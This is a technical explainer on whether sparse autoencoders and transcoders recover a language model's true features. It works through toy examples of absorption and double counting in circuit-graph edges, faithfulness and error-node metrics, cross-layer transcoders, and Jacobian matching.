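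These results don't contradict the evidence on seeds. When Peng and colleagues trained Gemini SAEs with a second seed, agreement fell with width in much the same way as in Paulo and Belrose's experiments:

| Latents | Matched across two seeds | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

One interpretation is that the common features are stable and the rare ones depend on the run. The headline figure of about 70 percent is for the middle-sized dictionary in the table, and persistence was lower in both the smaller and the larger one.

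A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard for studying coefficients, because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The blue-square direction has a cosine of 0.71 with blue, so it would count as a match. Random directions in thousands of dimensions rarely have such a high cosine, but a match doesn't show that two latents represent the same variable.

The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different data should share features. The researchers compared dictionaries with 16,384 latents, trained on different collections of text, some with Wikipedia material and some without. Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1 percent and the maximum 15 percent. This is good evidence that SAEs find structure that doesn't depend on one collection of texts. The shared structure could still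 come from language itself, since Heap and colleagues obtained explainable latents even from networks with random weights.

The third prediction concerned hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. Latents detected the categories best, on average, in the two largest dictionaries. In some cases, a general latent deteriorated at middle widths and then recovered. For Gemini, the researchers followed the latent that best detected words starting with "a" and measured the share of words with four two-letter beginnings on which it fired:

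| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included part of the general "a" direction, as expected from absorption. Peng and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary has room for only one latent that mixes the whole family, a medium one has a latent for each child that includes the parent, and a large one has separate latents for the parent and each child.

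However, the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same number of active latents as the largest ones. The medium dictionary may have lost its general latent mainly because it could use only 32 latents per text, not because it was too small. The original experiment raised this number along with the width, so the general latent's return isn't clear evidence that width alone helps.

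A higher number isn't always better, either. Using 128 active latents in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents lowered its persistence from 72.6 to 58.7 percent. The recovery principle requires the right sparsity, but nobody knows the true K of a real model.

Peng and colleagues tested embeddings, which are the models' final outputs, so no later layer reads them. The experiments therefore can't show whether coefficients match values that circuits use. They suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream of language models.

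### What uniqueness would settle

The coefficients could differ from the values that circuits read even if a layer satisfied all the conditions of Theorem 1. Peng and colleagues don't discuss the animals-and-attributes example, so what follows is an inference from their theorem.

Suppose each input mentions exactly one of the thousand animals. The animal dictionary then has M = 1,000 and K = 1. Richness requires only that each animal occur, and the isometry property requires only that no two animal directions coincide. Among a thousand random directions in fifty dimensions, the closest two overlap by about 0.6, so both conditions hold. The fifty attributes form a smaller dictionary. The theorem requires a smaller competitor to use at least two features, and describing an elephant takes all fifty. The attributes can't be the atomic features, because the activation vectors lie on only a thousand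 lines and don't vary enough to be rich in fifty attributes.

The theorem therefore selects the dictionary of animal directions. The elephant coefficient is 1, which is the value a circuit that reads the elephant direction receives. But other circuits read size and furriness, and this dictionary has no coefficients for them. Someone who already knows the size read-out direction can compute the size value by multiplying the elephant coefficient by the inner product of the elephant and size read-out directions, which gives about 0.14. But the dictionary doesn't show which direction that is, or that any circuit reads it.

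More varied inputs wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the layer could also combine an animal with extra size or furriness, and every pair of features occurred in enough different strengths to satisfy richness. The theorem could then select all 1,050 directions with K = 2, because the isometry property only rules out building a direction from a few others, and building an elephant from attributes takes far more. The size feature would have its own latent, but its coefficient for an ordinary elephant would still be 0, as it was for the bear.

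## What do wrong coefficients do to the edges of a circuit graph?

In a circuit graph, a coefficient is the value of a node and a factor in every edge that leaves it. If the coefficient differs from the value a circuit reads, the edges can still add up to the right total, but with part of that total attributed to the wrong latents. How much this matters depends on how researchers compute the edges and which ones they keep.

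### From a dictionary to a graph

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used method for building these graphs from SAE latents. Their main test case is subject–verb agreement. They give a model pairs of inputs that differ only in grammatical number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and summarise the model's answer with a metric m, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

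They first write each activation vector as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error:

a(x) = Σ_i z_i(x) d_i + b_dec + ε(x)

The two sides are equal, so the model's output stays the same. But the coefficients and the error ε are now separate quantities in the computation, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. Each coefficient at each token position becomes a node, and each error vector becomes an error node.

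A node's effect is the change in m when the model runs on the first input with that one node set to its value from the second. Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for every node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent circuits are, found that about 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example had nonzero scores. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects with gradients:

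effect of latent i ≈ Δz_i · ∂m/∂z_i = Δz_i ⟨d_i, g⟩

Here Δz_i is the difference in the coefficient between the two inputs, and g is the gradient of m with respect to the activation vector. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every node. The gradient acts as a read-out direction for the rest of the network, so the formula has the same form as the simple edge weight z_i ⟨d_i, b_j⟩.

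A gradient can give a poor estimate of the effect of a large change. Suppose a neuron subtracts 0.5 from its read-out value and applies a ReLU, and a latent raises the read-out value from 0.2 to 1. The neuron's output rises by 0.5, but the gradient at 0.2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over points between the two values. With the ten points that Marks and colleagues use, seven are above the threshold of 0.5, so the average gradient is 0.7. Multiplying it by the change of 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.56. They found the plain gradient estimate accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients.

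An edge's weight is the part of an earlier node's effect that passes directly through a later node. It is the product of three numbers: the change in the earlier node, the gradient of the later node with respect to the earlier one (treating all nodes in between as constant), and the gradient of m with respect to the later node. The researchers average these weights over many examples and discard the nodes and edges with small absolute effects.

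They then score the remaining nodes, C, for faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. m(C) is computed with every node outside C fixed at its average over the dataset. A score of 1 means C is enough to reproduce the model's average performance. Completeness is the same fraction computed for everything outside C. Its ideal score is 0, because removing the circuit should remove the model's ability to do the task.

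### Several causes for one bear

In the bear example, size has the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the first input contains none of these features and the second mentions a bear, so that each latent's change equals its coefficient. We can use the read-out value of one circuit at a time as the metric.

If the dictionary divides the vector evenly (λ = ½), the coefficients are 0.5 for bear, 0.4 for size and 0.3 for furriness. The circuit that reads bear then receives 0.5 from the bear latent, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from size and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 from furriness, which add up to the correct value of 1. The circuit that reads size receives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from the bear latent and 0.4 from the size latent, which add up to the correct value of 0.8.

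| Node values | Edges into the bear circuit | Edges into the size circuit | Edges into the furriness circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | bear 1 | bear 0.8 | bear 0.6 |
| λ = ½ | bear 0.5, size 0.32, furriness 0.18 | bear 0.4, size 0.4 | bear 0.3, furriness 0.3 |
| λ = 0 | size 0.64, furriness 0.36 | size 0.8 | furriness 0.6 |
| Read-out values | bear 1, size 0.64, furriness 0.36 | bear 0.8, size 0.8 | bear 0.6, furriness 0.6 |

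A graph of the variables the circuits use would have three edges, one from each feature to its own circuit, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6. No choice of λ gives this graph. With λ = 1, the graph has three edges with the right weights, but they all start at the bear latent.

Deleting a node can also give a misleading result. With an even split, deleting the size node lowers the size circuit's read-out value from 0.8 to 0.4, which makes the circuit look only half dependent on size. The same deletion would remove the whole signal if λ = 0 and have no effect if λ = 1.

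Using the read-out values as node values doubles every total, to 2, 1.6 and 1.2. An error node would hide the mistake, because the three latents add up to 2a, which makes the error −a, and the error node's edges of −1, −0.8 and −0.6 bring the totals back to the correct values.

### Parents and children

The parent–child dictionaries from the section on trained autoencoders can also change the sign of an edge. Suppose both features have the value 1 and their directions are orthonormal. The parent's coefficient is 1 + λ, and the child latent adds −λ times the parent's direction. A circuit that reads the parent's direction therefore receives 1 + λ from the parent latent and −λ from the child latent. These add up to 1 for any λ.

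| λ | Edge from parent | Edge from child | Read-out after deleting parent latent | Read-out after deleting child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With full absorption (λ = −1), the only edge into the circuit that reads the parent's direction comes from the child. If the parent is "starts with S" and the child is "short", the graph attributes the first letter entirely to a latent for one word. With λ = 0.5, "short" seems to inhibit the circuit for the letter S. The network does the same computation for every value of λ. A circuit that reads the child's direction always receives 1 from the child latent and nothing from the parent, so its part of the graph is correct.

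Pruning an inhibitory edge can raise faithfulness above 1. When λ = 0.5, keeping only the parent latent and setting the child latent to zero gives the circuit 1.5 instead of 1.

When researchers average effects over many inputs, absorption can also lead them to prune latents that matter for only a few. A latent for "short" may have a large effect on one word and none on thousands of others, so its average effect is tiny. The forum post *How Do SAE Circuits Fail?* describes a similar pattern in Gemma 2B. Over 5,000 prompts asking for the first letter of words that start with E, two latents had average effects about ten times as large as any other latent's. But in about 20 percent of the prompts, some other latent had the largest effect, and a graph with only the two main latents would omit it.

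The post mentions absorption as one speculative explanation. However, an absorbing latent's decoder direction should overlap with the general latent's, and the top latent had a cosine above 0.025 with either main latent in only 6 percent of the failures, while nearly a quarter of all latents did. The post also suggests that backup latents take over when the main ones are inactive.

### When both ends of an edge are latents

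The later node in a circuit graph is often a latent too, and its dictionary may divide the vector differently. Suppose a layer passes the parent and child on unchanged, but the earlier dictionary has λ = 0 and the later one has λ = −1. The later parent latent is then active when the parent occurs alone and inactive when the child is also present, so its coefficient equals the earlier parent coefficient minus the earlier child coefficient.

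A graph for one prompt would usually leave out the silent latent. But a method that compares coefficients across many prompts would find an inhibitory edge from child to parent, even though the network has only copied a vector. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) use such a method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. They predict each later coefficient from the earlier ones using linear regression with an L1 penalty, and draw an edge wherever the fitted weight isn't zero. In the parent–child example, the fitted weights would be close to 1 and −1. The method needs no backward passes, and on a benchmark with known circuits it was about as accurate as gradient methods while using much less compute. Yin and colleagues call the result a "dependency skeleton" and don't present the weights as causal effects.

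### A thousand animals

In Bushnaq's example of a thousand animals and fifty attributes, the elephant's weight on a typical attribute is about 0.14, and the squares of its fifty weights add up to 1.

| Dictionary | Elephant circuit, given an elephant | Size circuit, given an elephant | Size circuit, over all animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals only | one edge of 1 | one edge of 0.14 | 1,000 edges |
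| Attributes only | 50 edges averaging 0.02 | one edge of 0.14 | one edge |
| Even split | one edge of 0.5 and 50 averaging 0.01 | two edges of 0.07 | 1,001 edges |

The animal dictionary gives a simple graph for the elephant circuit and a complicated one for the size circuit. The attribute dictionary does the opposite. With an even split, both graphs are complicated.

Pruning makes this worse. If a researcher uses the even split and discards every edge below 0.1, the elephant circuit keeps its edge of 0.5 but loses the fifty small edges that carried the other half of the signal. A neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would then output zero, even though every edge weight was calculated correctly. Averaging over animals causes a similar problem for the size circuit. If all thousand animals are equally common, each one's average edge into that circuit is a thousandth of its weight when that animal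 is present, so all the edges fall below any practical cutoff.

### What stays the same when the dictionary changes

Adding up the estimated effects of all the nodes at one layer shows which parts of a graph don't depend on the dictionary:

Σ_i Δz_i ⟨d_i, g⟩ + ⟨Δε, g⟩ = ⟨Δa, g⟩

The right side contains only the change in the activation vector and the gradient, so the sum of all contributions is the same for every dictionary. If two dictionaries reconstruct the vector with the same error, the sum over the latents alone and the result of deleting all the latents at once are also the same.

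Wrong coefficients can change the number of edges, their individual weights and signs, and the effect of deleting a single node. In the bear example, the number of edges went from three to seven to four, and in the parent–child example, the child's edge went from −0.5 to 1.

The scale of the coefficients doesn't change the edges, because doubling a coefficient and halving the length of its decoder direction leaves the edge the same. Shrinkage makes a feature's edges too small. If a feature has strength 2 but its coefficient has shrunk to 1.8, its edge to a circuit that reads its direction is 1.8, and the missing 0.2 comes from the error node.

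### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested their method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and on Gemma-2-2B. They used prompts of the form "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", and three similar or simpler constructions. They scored only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because the early layers mostly process specific words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuits.

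About 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half. For Gemma, the figures were 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Deleting a few nodes eliminated performance on the task, while the same effect required deleting hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

These numbers are only weak evidence that latents have correct coefficients or are much closer to the model's variables than neurons are, because absorption also makes a circuit smaller. The comparison also depended on which neurons the researchers chose. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that the earlier comparison used the MLP's outputs. When they instead used the activations inside the MLP, just after the nonlinearity, circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. With a better gradient method,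 about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on the same task, about as few as with SAE latents. Far more edges were needed, about 100,000 for 80 percent faithfulness.

The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were much less faithful than the larger ones. To keep the number of nodes manageable, they chose a threshold that gave a faithfulness of 0.21 for both the Pythia circuit, which had 86 nodes, and the Gemma circuit, which had 223. In the first version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) interpreted a Pythia circuit with 69 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.19.

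The mechanisms found in these circuits are plausible. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause between subject and verb, where the model needs that information. The circuits for relative clauses and for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars") shared more than 85 percent of their latents. But on their own, the interpreted nodes reproduced only about a fifth of the model's performance. Scores could be this low because features are divided among many latents, which leaves much of the signal in small effects that pruning removes. They could also be low because the computation really does have many parts, and the scores can't distinguish these explanations.

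Average faithfulness can also be too high. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* repeated the relative-clause experiment on Gemma with a circuit of about 1,000 nodes. The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.833, but some prompts had scores far outside the range from 0 to 1. This happened mostly when the full model was unsure of the answer, because the denominator of the score was then close to zero. On the prompts where the model clearly preferred the right verb, the average was only 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. Its nodes were selected with the plain gradient, so the original circuits may not have the same problem.

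### What the error nodes hold

Error nodes have no labels, but in the Pythia SAEs the errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activation vectors. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance on the agreement task, more than removing those of the attention and MLP layers did.

Error nodes also distort comparisons between dictionaries. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, another forum post, notes that a worse SAE leaves more information in its error node, which counts as one node however much it carries. A circuit built with a worse SAE may therefore need fewer nodes to reach a given faithfulness. A dictionary that reconstructed nothing would give a perfectly faithful circuit made only of error nodes. The share of the total effect that passes through error nodes is a better measure for comparing dictionaries. Marks and colleagues noticed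 in 2024 that this share was smaller for better SAEs.

Even this share does not measure double counting. In the bear example, the reconstruction is exact for every λ, so the error node is zero whether the edges are right or wrong.

The follow-up study on Gemma tested what the residual stream's error nodes contribute by fixing them at their average values at the last token before the verb, in all but the final two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values then raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through latents that the dictionary contains. A graph without the error nodes would show those latents but not what produced them.

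A commenter suggested instead that removing the errors disrupts later layers by giving them unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that replacing an error node with its value from the paired prompt shifted the model toward the other verb form. That result is hard to explain if the errors carry no information about the subject, although both explanations could be partly right.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that much of an SAE's error is predictable from the activation vector, and that the outputs of earlier SAEs explain part of the error. Researchers may therefore be able to replace part of a graph's error node with edges from earlier latents. But one component of the error stayed constant as the SAEs grew at a fixed sparsity, so larger SAEs alone may not remove it.

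The Gemma 9B project avoids error nodes by inserting only four SAEs into the residual stream, about ten layers apart. It also replaces node-by-node scoring with a search for a set of latents that together reproduce the model's answer. In the parent–child example with λ = 0.5, such a search would tend to keep the negative edge, because the parent alone would overshoot. One circuit reached 95 percent faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents. The graph shows which latents matter at those four layers, but not how the layers in between compute them.

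The researchers used one of these circuits to predict a mistake the model would make. When the model predicted the output of Python code that looks up a name in a dictionary, it relied on latents that detect repeated words. The researchers therefore wrote a prompt in which the name appeared in the dictionary only as a value, not as a key. Python would report an error, but the model gave "1" a probability of 66 percent and the start of an error message only 7.8 percent. The researchers' prediction depended on when the latents fire, and it would have worked even if the latents' coefficients had been wrong by a factor of two.

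### Merging latents into supernodes

Researchers often merge related latents into one node, called a supernode, and add up their edges. Marks and colleagues do this when they summarise their agreement circuits. Summed contributions are more stable than individual ones, so merging might seem to solve double counting.

Merging works well for simple splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L. It also gives the right total for absorption, because a supernode of the parent and child latents sends 1 to the parent circuit for every λ. But the graph no longer shows whether that signal came from the parent or the child.

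When features combine freely, their groups of latents need to overlap. In the dictionary with one latent for each kind of coloured shape, the blue-square latent belongs to both the "blue" group and the "square" group. If we put it in only one group, the other feature loses part of its signal.

The bear has the same problem, and letting supernodes overlap brings back the double counting. With an even split, the size supernode has to include the bear latent to send the size circuit the full 0.8. The bear supernode has to include all three latents to send the bear circuit 1, but it also sends the size circuit another 0.8. Together, the two supernodes send the size circuit 1.6, twice what it actually receives. If each latent belongs to only one supernode, the totals are correct, but at least one circuit receives part of its signal from the wrong supernode.

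One possible fix is to divide each latent's direction among the supernodes instead of assigning the whole latent to one. For example, the part of the bear direction along size could go to the size supernode when we draw the size circuit's edges. But this requires knowing the direction the size circuit reads, which the dictionary doesn't provide.

Groups of latents are more useful for interventions. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They judged 55 of the 67 latents in its circuit irrelevant to profession, mostly because those latents responded to gender, and deleted them. On a balanced set of biographies, the share of the classifier's answers that matched gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance, while its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to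 88.5 percent. Deleting the same number of random latents had almost no effect.

Arora and colleagues intervened on groups of neurons in Llama as it answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons with large effects, they picked 23 and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

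If several latents share the gender signal, deleting all of them removes it even if their coefficients are wrong. Such an intervention therefore can't confirm the weight of any single edge.

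## Do transcoders give more faithful graphs?

Much of a language model's nonlinear computation happens inside its MLPs, while SAE latents describe only the activation vectors before and after them. So an edge that passes through an MLP is usually a gradient estimate that holds for one input. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sparse approximation, which makes the edges exact. But the approximation may reach the right output through steps the network doesn't take.

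### Edges through an MLP

Suppose an MLP neuron outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two SAE latents. When only the first latent is active, at strength 0.8, the neuron outputs 0 and small changes to the latent have no effect. When both are active at 0.8, the neuron outputs 0.6, and a small change to the first latent changes the output by the same amount. The first latent's edge to the neuron, computed as strength times gradient, is therefore 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A typical SAE latent feeds many neurons, each with its own threshold, so its edges can change in many ways from input to input.

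*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one input. That result doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the later latent too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE's and the same kind of training loss, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. The nonlinear step therefore happens inside each latent. If we ignore attention and normalisation, a latent's output reaches the next transcoder's encoder through additions only. The simple edge weight z_i ⟨d_i, b_j⟩, where b_j is the later latent's encoder row, is then exact, and only z_i depends on the input.

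This makes it possible to study some latents from weights alone. For one latent in GPT-2's first layer, the researchers took the inner product of its encoder row with every token's embedding. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the latent seems to detect mostly Polish surnames. In a blind comparison on another model, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents.

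A transcoder coefficient also means something different from an SAE coefficient, which is the amount of a direction that the activation vector contains. The transcoder coefficient is a response to a read-out of that vector, and the encoder row that produces the read-out reads the same vector as the MLP's neurons.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested whether transcoders find a network's real units better than SAEs do. They trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active on a token, so each MLP output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, the sparse structure an SAE assumes. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

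The neurons' output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with their closest decoder directions in the transcoder, compared with 0.465 in the SAE. The transcoder still did better when the researchers gave both methods the wrong sparsity. This is good evidence that training a dictionary to imitate a computation recovers its parts better than training one to reconstruct the computation's output. However, a cosine of 0.709 is a loose match, and the researchers supplied the correct dictionary size, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

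### Circuit tracing step by step

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs from cross-layer transcoders. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} z^k

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus the penalty

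λ Σ_i tanh(c ‖D_i‖ z_i)

where D_i consists of all of latent i's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts active latents. The researchers trained dictionaries of up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with its reconstruction. This replacement model chose the same most likely token as the original on about 50 percent of test prompts. The prompts were fairly difficult, because they kept only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Errors also build up, since each layer receives the mistakes of the layers before it. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful replacement would perform about equally well whether its input was the original network's activations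 or its own.

To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which adds error nodes and holds attention and normalisation fixed for that prompt. Without attention, the edge from latent s to a later latent t is

z_s ⟨Σ_ℓ d_s^ℓ, b_t⟩

where the sum covers the layers that s writes to before t reads. Paths through attention add similar terms, each scaled by the fixed attention weights.

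Fixing attention hides why the model moved information between tokens. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model found it by matching the word "Aunt".

The last step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these edges, A² contains the strengths of all two-edge paths, A³ those of all three-edge paths, and so on. The total is

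A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98 percent of the remaining influence.

When features overlap, taking absolute values can assign influence to a latent that should have none. In the parent–child example with λ = 0.5, the parent's circuit receives 1.5 from the parent latent and −0.5 from the child latent. After taking absolute values and rescaling, the child latent gets 25 percent of the influence on this circuit, even though the circuit doesn't depend on the child feature.

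### Scores and perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues score their graphs in two ways. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels through latents and not through error nodes. Completeness is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from latents or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on important nodes. They compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones, whose latents write only to their own layer's output. The scores below come from a prompt that the model continues with "telephone", and the path lengths from a prompt about countries' capitals:

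| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score may come mostly from its shorter paths. If 80 percent of the influence avoids error nodes at each step, a path length of 2.3 steps gives a score of 0.8^2.3, or about 0.60. For the per-layer transcoder, 78 percent per step and a path length of 3.7 give about 0.40. This rough calculation combines figures from two prompts, but it comes close to both scores without assuming that either dictionary has better latents.

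Completeness can stay high even when a transcoder no longer fits the network. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, but kept using a cross-layer transcoder trained on the unedited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other subjects.

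*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for open-source cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the latents match the network's own intermediate steps, because both scores measure only how much of the graph's influence comes from error nodes.

Perturbations test this more directly. Ameisen and colleagues ablated the latents in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how later latents changed in the original network. The size of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. They note, however, that direct edges are almost certain to pass such a test. The intervention changes the vector along a decoder direction, and the edge is defined as that direction's inner product with the later encoder row, so only the effects that pass through several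 latents provide real evidence.

The researchers also applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original network, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the differences grew over further layers. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar cosines, so the cross-layer design has no clear advantage on this test.

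The fixed part of an edge was also less informative than hoped in the original transcoder work. For a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the largest fixed weights led to latents with no obvious connection to games. In a sample of 1,000 latents, many of even the largest positive weights connected pairs that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such weights are a form of interference between dictionary elements, and they probably never affect the network's behaviour. Weighting the connections by how often the latents are active together removes many of these interference weights, but it also hides inhibition, because a latent is rarely active at the same time as one it suppresses.

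### Overlapping features in a transcoder

In the bear example, an SAE couldn't use the read-out values 1, 0.8 and 0.6 as coefficients because its decoder had to rebuild the input vector (0.8, 0.6). A transcoder doesn't have this constraint. Suppose an MLP has one neuron each for bear, size and furriness. On the input "bear", they output 1, 0.8 and 0.6 along three perpendicular unit vectors. Three latents that copy the neurons have exactly the right coefficients and reproduce the MLP's output.

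Sparsity favours a different solution, in which one latent responds only to the bear and writes all three outputs. The size latent reads along (1, −4/3), which gives 1 for a large house, (1, 0), but 0 for the bear. The furriness latent reads along (−3/4, 1), which gives 1 for a furry rug, (0, 1), and 0 for the bear. The outputs for all three inputs are still correct, but the bear now activates one latent instead of three. The L1 penalty, scaled by the length of the decoder vectors, falls from 2.4 to 1.41.

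The size latent again misses the bear's size, as in an SAE with absorption. The solution also fails on inputs that weren't in the training data. Suppose the bear latent computes ReLU(2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 2.5), which is 1 for the bear and 0 for the house and the rug. For an unusually large bear, (1, 0.6), the bear latent's coefficient is 1.5 and the size latent's is 0.2. Together they write 1.4 along the size output, but the network writes 1.

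Ameisen and colleagues found such problems in practice. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also became more specific as the dictionary grew. They also describe absorption, such as a latent for US cities that leaves out New York and Los Angeles. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that splitting and absorption did not appear by default in their per-layer transcoders, so the extent of the problem probably depends on the training method.

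### A memorised data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, produced a similar rearrangement in a network with a known computation. The network takes the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

On random sparse inputs, a transcoder recovered almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made about 5 percent of the training inputs identical copies of one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a latent that detects p and writes p as the output:

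p · ReLU(λ⟨p, x⟩ − b)

The network has no unit dedicated to p and processes it like any other input. The latents for the first three coordinates also rotated so that they did not activate on p. For example, a latent that reads along (1, −½, −½) gives 1 for (1, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1, 1). The ordinary solution needs three latents for p, while memorising p needs only one. Whether the extra latent formed depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

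Language models memorise some texts, and a transcoder latent for one of those texts would be correct. But a transcoder may also learn a latent for a text the model hasn't memorised, merely because that text occurs often in the transcoder's training data. Sparsity and reconstruction error can be equally good in both cases.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. At p, the network's Jacobian for the first three coordinates is

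1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1

because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising latent has a Jacobian in which all nine entries equal λ, so each output depends on all three inputs. No single latent can match the network here. Its Jacobian has rank one, and the best rank-one approximation to this matrix still leaves two thirds of its squared size unexplained.

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

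‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

where the norm sums the squares of all entries. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive. But for a random vector v with independent entries of mean zero and variance one, the average of ‖(J_MLP − J_transcoder)v‖² equals the same quantity, and each sample is cheap to compute. In the toy model, the added loss removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

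A transcoder can partly avoid an L1 penalty by adding latents with large weights and very negative biases, which barely activate but change the Jacobian a great deal. A tanh penalty penalizes these latents more.

Olah also argues against matching the Jacobian exactly. Suppose a layer in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, which also help to represent other features. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and about nine small ones for the neurons' other uses. A transcoder that matched all ten components would copy the interference from those other uses along with the computation. Nobody knows how much of the mismatch in a real model is interference that a good transcoder should ignore.

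### Jacobians of real transcoders

The mismatch in real models is large. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the Jacobians of transcoders matched the original MLP's less closely as the transcoders grew. One limit is that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active latents. They proposed replacing each latent with a small linear transformation that switches on for certain inputs. At the same sparsity, this design matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. It may also avoid some very narrow latents, such as the one Ameisen and colleagues found for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. But the transformations have no fixed output directions, so the graphs are harder to use.

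For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. The latents whose encoder and decoder both closely matched a single neuron reached about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together reached about 0.05. In the later layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons did as well as the whole transcoder or better.

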